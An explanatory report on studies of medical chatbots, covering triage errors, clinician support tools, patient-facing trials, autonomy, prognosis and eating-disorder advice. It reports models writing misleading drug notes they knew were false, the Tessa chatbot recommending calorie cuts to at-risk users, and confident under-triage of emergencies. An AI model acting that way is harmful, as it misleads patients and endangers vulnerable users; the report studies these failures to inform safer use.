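| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
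|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| As a patient might write it | One of four letters | 21% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |

Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the free-text answers. All the errors in the last row were answers graded as "within 24 to 48 hours", but the advice in many of them was to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if, for instance, a blood sugar reading was high. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages depended on something the patient had to check or report. A physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe and disagreed with the original study about how urgent the asthma case was.

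Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version of the reply that letting models chat naturally fixes the problem. They have withdrawn that claim, which the new results contradict.

The reply is a good reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. It is a much weaker reason to trust the product, which the researchers couldn't test because it wasn't available in Australia. A plan such as "check your ketones, and go in if they are high" is sound advice for someone who has a meter and reads to the end, but many participants in the British study failed to pick out the right part of a simpler answer.

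Hua and colleagues tested whether models ask for missing information before recommending anything. In May 2026, they told ChatGPT-5.5 only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" Its reply advised sitting down, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, went through common causes and ended with questions. A dizzy person needs the questions first, because the answers determine which advice applies.

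When the right next step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies across 11 models did so, even though the prompt told the models to be brief, safe and focused on action. The correct labels are somewhat uncertain, because GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified the replies, and the people who checked the cases were a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee.

Newer models still misjudge urgency, some more often than others. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 8% of high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Each rate is based on only 50 answers, so ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could be from about 3% to 19%. Asking a chatbot how sure it is doesn't help much. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage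 across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 emergencies that chatbots had rated as less urgent, each time with high confidence.

### Tools that advise clinicians

A clinician who uses a model can catch its mistakes before they reach the patient. The largest trial of a tool used this way took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of the care. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a program that checked their notes and warned them of possible errors. The program ran on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026), and cost about four US cents per patient.

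Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore does not rule out a modest benefit. Experts who reviewed the notes found more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans in the group with the tool.

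An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors over nearly 40,000 visits. Fewer measured errors don't necessarily make patients better, partly because many common illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does. Officers also often didn't take the advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 19.5% in full and ignored 23.2%.

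### Chatbots that talk to patients

Google tested AMIE, a medical chatbot built on its Gemini 2.5 models, with patients of a Boston clinic in 2025. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report that 100 adults described their problem to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked questions, suggested possible diagnoses and sent a summary to the clinician. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though supervisors did add a clarification or correction in three cases. (Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts this at as many as six.)

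AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis for 56% of the 98 patients who kept their appointment, and its full list of up to seven suggestions included the diagnosis for 90%. These figures may be too favourable, because no test confirmed the diagnosis in 52 cases and most clinicians who answered a survey had seen AMIE's list or summary before making their diagnosis. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each treatment plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective.

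The trial had no comparison group, and the clinic had already screened out emergencies. It also excluded mental health problems, known pregnancies and anyone under 18. There were no safety stops in 100 conversations, but the true rate could still be about 3%, which would be high for a service without a physician watching. Google has since announced a nationwide randomised study, in Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

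In a Chinese trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2,069 patients either talked to a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist or saw the specialist directly. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes after PreA and 4.4 minutes without it, and patients who used PreA found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Saving over a minute per patient matters in a crowded hospital, but neither outcome measures whether patients got better treatment.

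In both of these studies, the patient was about to see a doctor anyway. A wrong answer is most dangerous for someone who reads it and decides not to make an appointment, and neither study included anyone like that.

### A patient's choice and a patient's safety

A chatbot that gives accurate medical information still has to handle decisions that medicine can't settle. An adult who understands the consequences can refuse a treatment, even one that might save their life. Suppose a woman with breast cancer tells a chatbot that she doesn't want chemotherapy. If chemotherapy would cut her risk of a recurrence from 12% to 9%, three in a hundred women like her would avoid a recurrence by having it. The other 97 would go through it without that benefit, so declining is reasonable. If it would cut the risk from 50% to 25%, she might still decline, but she ought to know what she is giving up. A chatbot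 can respect her choice and protect her by making sure she has asked her oncologist what her risk is with and without chemotherapy.

Doing whatever a user asks is a poor form of respect, because people can't choose well based on false information. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on illogical requests about medicines. A typical request was for a note telling people to take a generic drug instead of the brand-name version because the brand-name version supposedly had new side effects, although the two are the same drug. The models could match the brand and generic names, but the GPT models, including GPT-4o, wrote the misleading note every time, and the most resistant Llama model did so in 42% of cases.

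When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94% of the requests and explained why. The models therefore had the relevant knowledge but had followed the instruction anyway. All five models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products, but a patient who asks for help with a mistaken plan still depends on how a developer balances accuracy against following instructions.

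### Prognosis, time and the family

A man with advanced cancer reads that people with his diagnosis live for a median of 12 months, and asks a chatbot if he has a year left. A vague answer about every patient being different may comfort him but leave him unable to plan. "Yes, about a year" is blunt and wrong, because a median means that half of patients live longer. If the risk of dying were the same every month, a quarter of patients would die within about 5 months, a quarter would live for more than 24, and a tenth for more than 40. Real risks change over time, so these figures are only an illustration, but a range like this is more frank and more hopeful than the single number. Some people don't want any numbers, so the chatbot should ask first.

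A patient may have to choose between living longer and having a better quality of life. Suppose treatment would give him 12 months at a quality of life he rates at 50% of full health, while stopping it would give him 9 months at 80%. Multiplying time by quality gives the equivalent of 6 months in full health with treatment and 7.2 without. But if his daughter is getting married in ten months, he may sensibly choose treatment. A chatbot that applied the formula without asking what he wanted the time for would give him the wrong advice.

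The daughter might write to the chatbot herself and ask how to keep the diagnosis from her father. This is normal in some families, and he may even want it, but the chatbot has only her account. It could suggest that she or the doctor ask him how much he wants to know, so that he can decide without having the news forced on him.

A chatbot's medical advice can also change when a case description mentions that family or friends played down the symptoms. In the ChatGPT Health test, adding this detail to cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 32 changed recommendations, 30 stayed within the range that Ramaswamy and colleagues considered acceptable, so the detail rarely made the advice unsafe. But even a change within that range could mean that a patient waits a day longer for care.

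### Clinical ethics cases

*Socio-Demographic Modifiers Shape Large Language Models' Ethical Decisions* (Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 100 textbook dilemmas from medical ethics and recorded which principle they put first. The models most often favoured fairness and avoiding harm. All nine changed some of their answers when the researchers added details such as the patient's income or ethnicity. They gave more weight to the patient's own choice when the patient came from a marginalised group, which could mean showing these patients more respect or giving them less protection.

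A doctor might have good reason to consider a patient's income, for example if a treatment is expensive. But if income has no bearing on the dilemma and still changes a chatbot's answer, two patients with the same problem get different advice, and neither can find out.

Models can also answer a famous case instead of the one the user describes. *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (Soffer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test adapted from a well-known dilemma in which parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. In the adapted version the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, but several models still recommended overriding their refusal. Such errors are easy to spot in a test, but a frightened family may not realise that the advice concerns somebody else's situation.

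### Diet advice and eating disorders

Some advice is good for most people who ask for it and dangerous for a few. Someone who wants to lose weight might ask a chatbot for a meal plan with 500 fewer calories a day and a reminder to weigh themselves every week. Doctors give many overweight adults similar advice. But someone recovering from anorexia might send exactly the same message, and for them, counting calories and weighing themselves can cause a relapse.

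The best-known example is Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered as one of its remaining resources when it was closing its telephone helpline. In May 2023, the activist Sharon Maxwell published replies in which Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. The association took Tessa offline within days.

Tessa had originally used scripted replies, and in a trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, that version slightly reduced their worries about weight and shape. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had later added generative AI features, so people's confidence in the new version was based on a trial of the earlier one. The association said it hadn't known about the change, while Cass said its contract allowed it.

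Ordinary safety tests can miss advice that is unsafe for vulnerable users, because raters usually see only the question and the answer. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2025), raters scored health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with or without a description of the user's circumstances. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 5 out of 7 (safe) without the description and about 3 (somewhat unsafe) with it. The study was exploratory and used invented users, so the size of the drop may differ for real users.

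The scores did not improve significantly when the researchers added the details that people said they would normally mention about their situation. People may leave out the most important details, or the models may not make enough use of them.

The chatbot could instead ask people whether they have had an eating disorder before giving them a calorie plan. If a million people requested a plan and 2% of them had had an eating disorder, the question would delay 980,000 people by a few seconds and give 20,000 a chance to get different advice, such as regular meals without numbers and a referral to a specialist. That is worth the delay, even if many of the 20,000 don't answer truthfully. For those who hide the illness, the chatbot also needs a limit that applies to everyone, such as refusing to plan meals at dangerously low calorie levels.

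Stored information could make the question unnecessary. ChatGPT now has a space for medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* But a woman of 40 may not want an illness she had at 16 to affect every recipe she asks for. She could decide once whether the chatbot should take it into account, and change her mind later. But if she is becoming ill again, she may switch the protection off just when she needs it, so the chatbot should keep the minimum calorie limit whatever she chooses.

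### Sick children and their parents

When a child is ill, a parent usually describes the symptoms, which adds a step where details can get lost. A two-year-old can't say that her neck hurts, and her father may not know that neck pain matters. There is very little evidence on how well chatbots handle such conversations. The British study recruited adults to play the patient, AMIE's trial excluded children, and neither included parents asking about a child.

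The available studies mostly concern professionals. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared chatbots' and nurses' urgency ratings for about 1,500 children with physicians' ratings. ChatGPT 4o agreed with the physicians in 76.1% of cases, nurses in 53.1% and Grok 3 in 47.0%. The comparison treats the physicians' ratings as always correct, and a hospital's description of a child is much better than what most parents could type.

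In the Kenyan trial, 3,553 of the 9,347 patients analysed (38%) were under 18. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool's effect depended on age. When officers assessed children under five for acute malnutrition, they diagnosed it in 38% of children with the tool and 36% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual children may still have benefited. One clinician told Michigan Public that, without the tool, she would have sent home a child with a heart defect.

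Parents normally consent to a young child's treatment, and courts can overrule them if a refusal would put the child in serious danger. Older children's rights vary by country. In England, a child under 16 can consent if they understand the treatment well enough, and the law presumes that 16- and 17-year-olds can, though a court may override a refusal. In most American states, parents decide until the child is 18, with exceptions such as treatment for sexually transmitted infections. A chatbot therefore can't tell a 15-year-old whether she needs her mother's permission without knowing where she lives and what the treatment is. It also can't assess whether she understands a treatment well enough to consent, because a clinician has to judge that after talking to her about it.

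The conflict between hope and frankness is hardest when the patient is a child. Suppose a 14-year-old boy with leukaemia asks a chatbot if he is going to die, after his parents have asked the doctors not to discuss it with him. Without his test results, the chatbot can't give him a prognosis. It shouldn't promise that he will be fine, and a survival rate for all children with leukaemia could make his chances seem better or worse than they are. It can tell him that it doesn't know, that he is allowed to ask, and that a nurse or doctor on his ward can look at his results and answer him. It could also help him write the question down, so that he doesn't have to find the words when he raises it with his parents or the ward staff.
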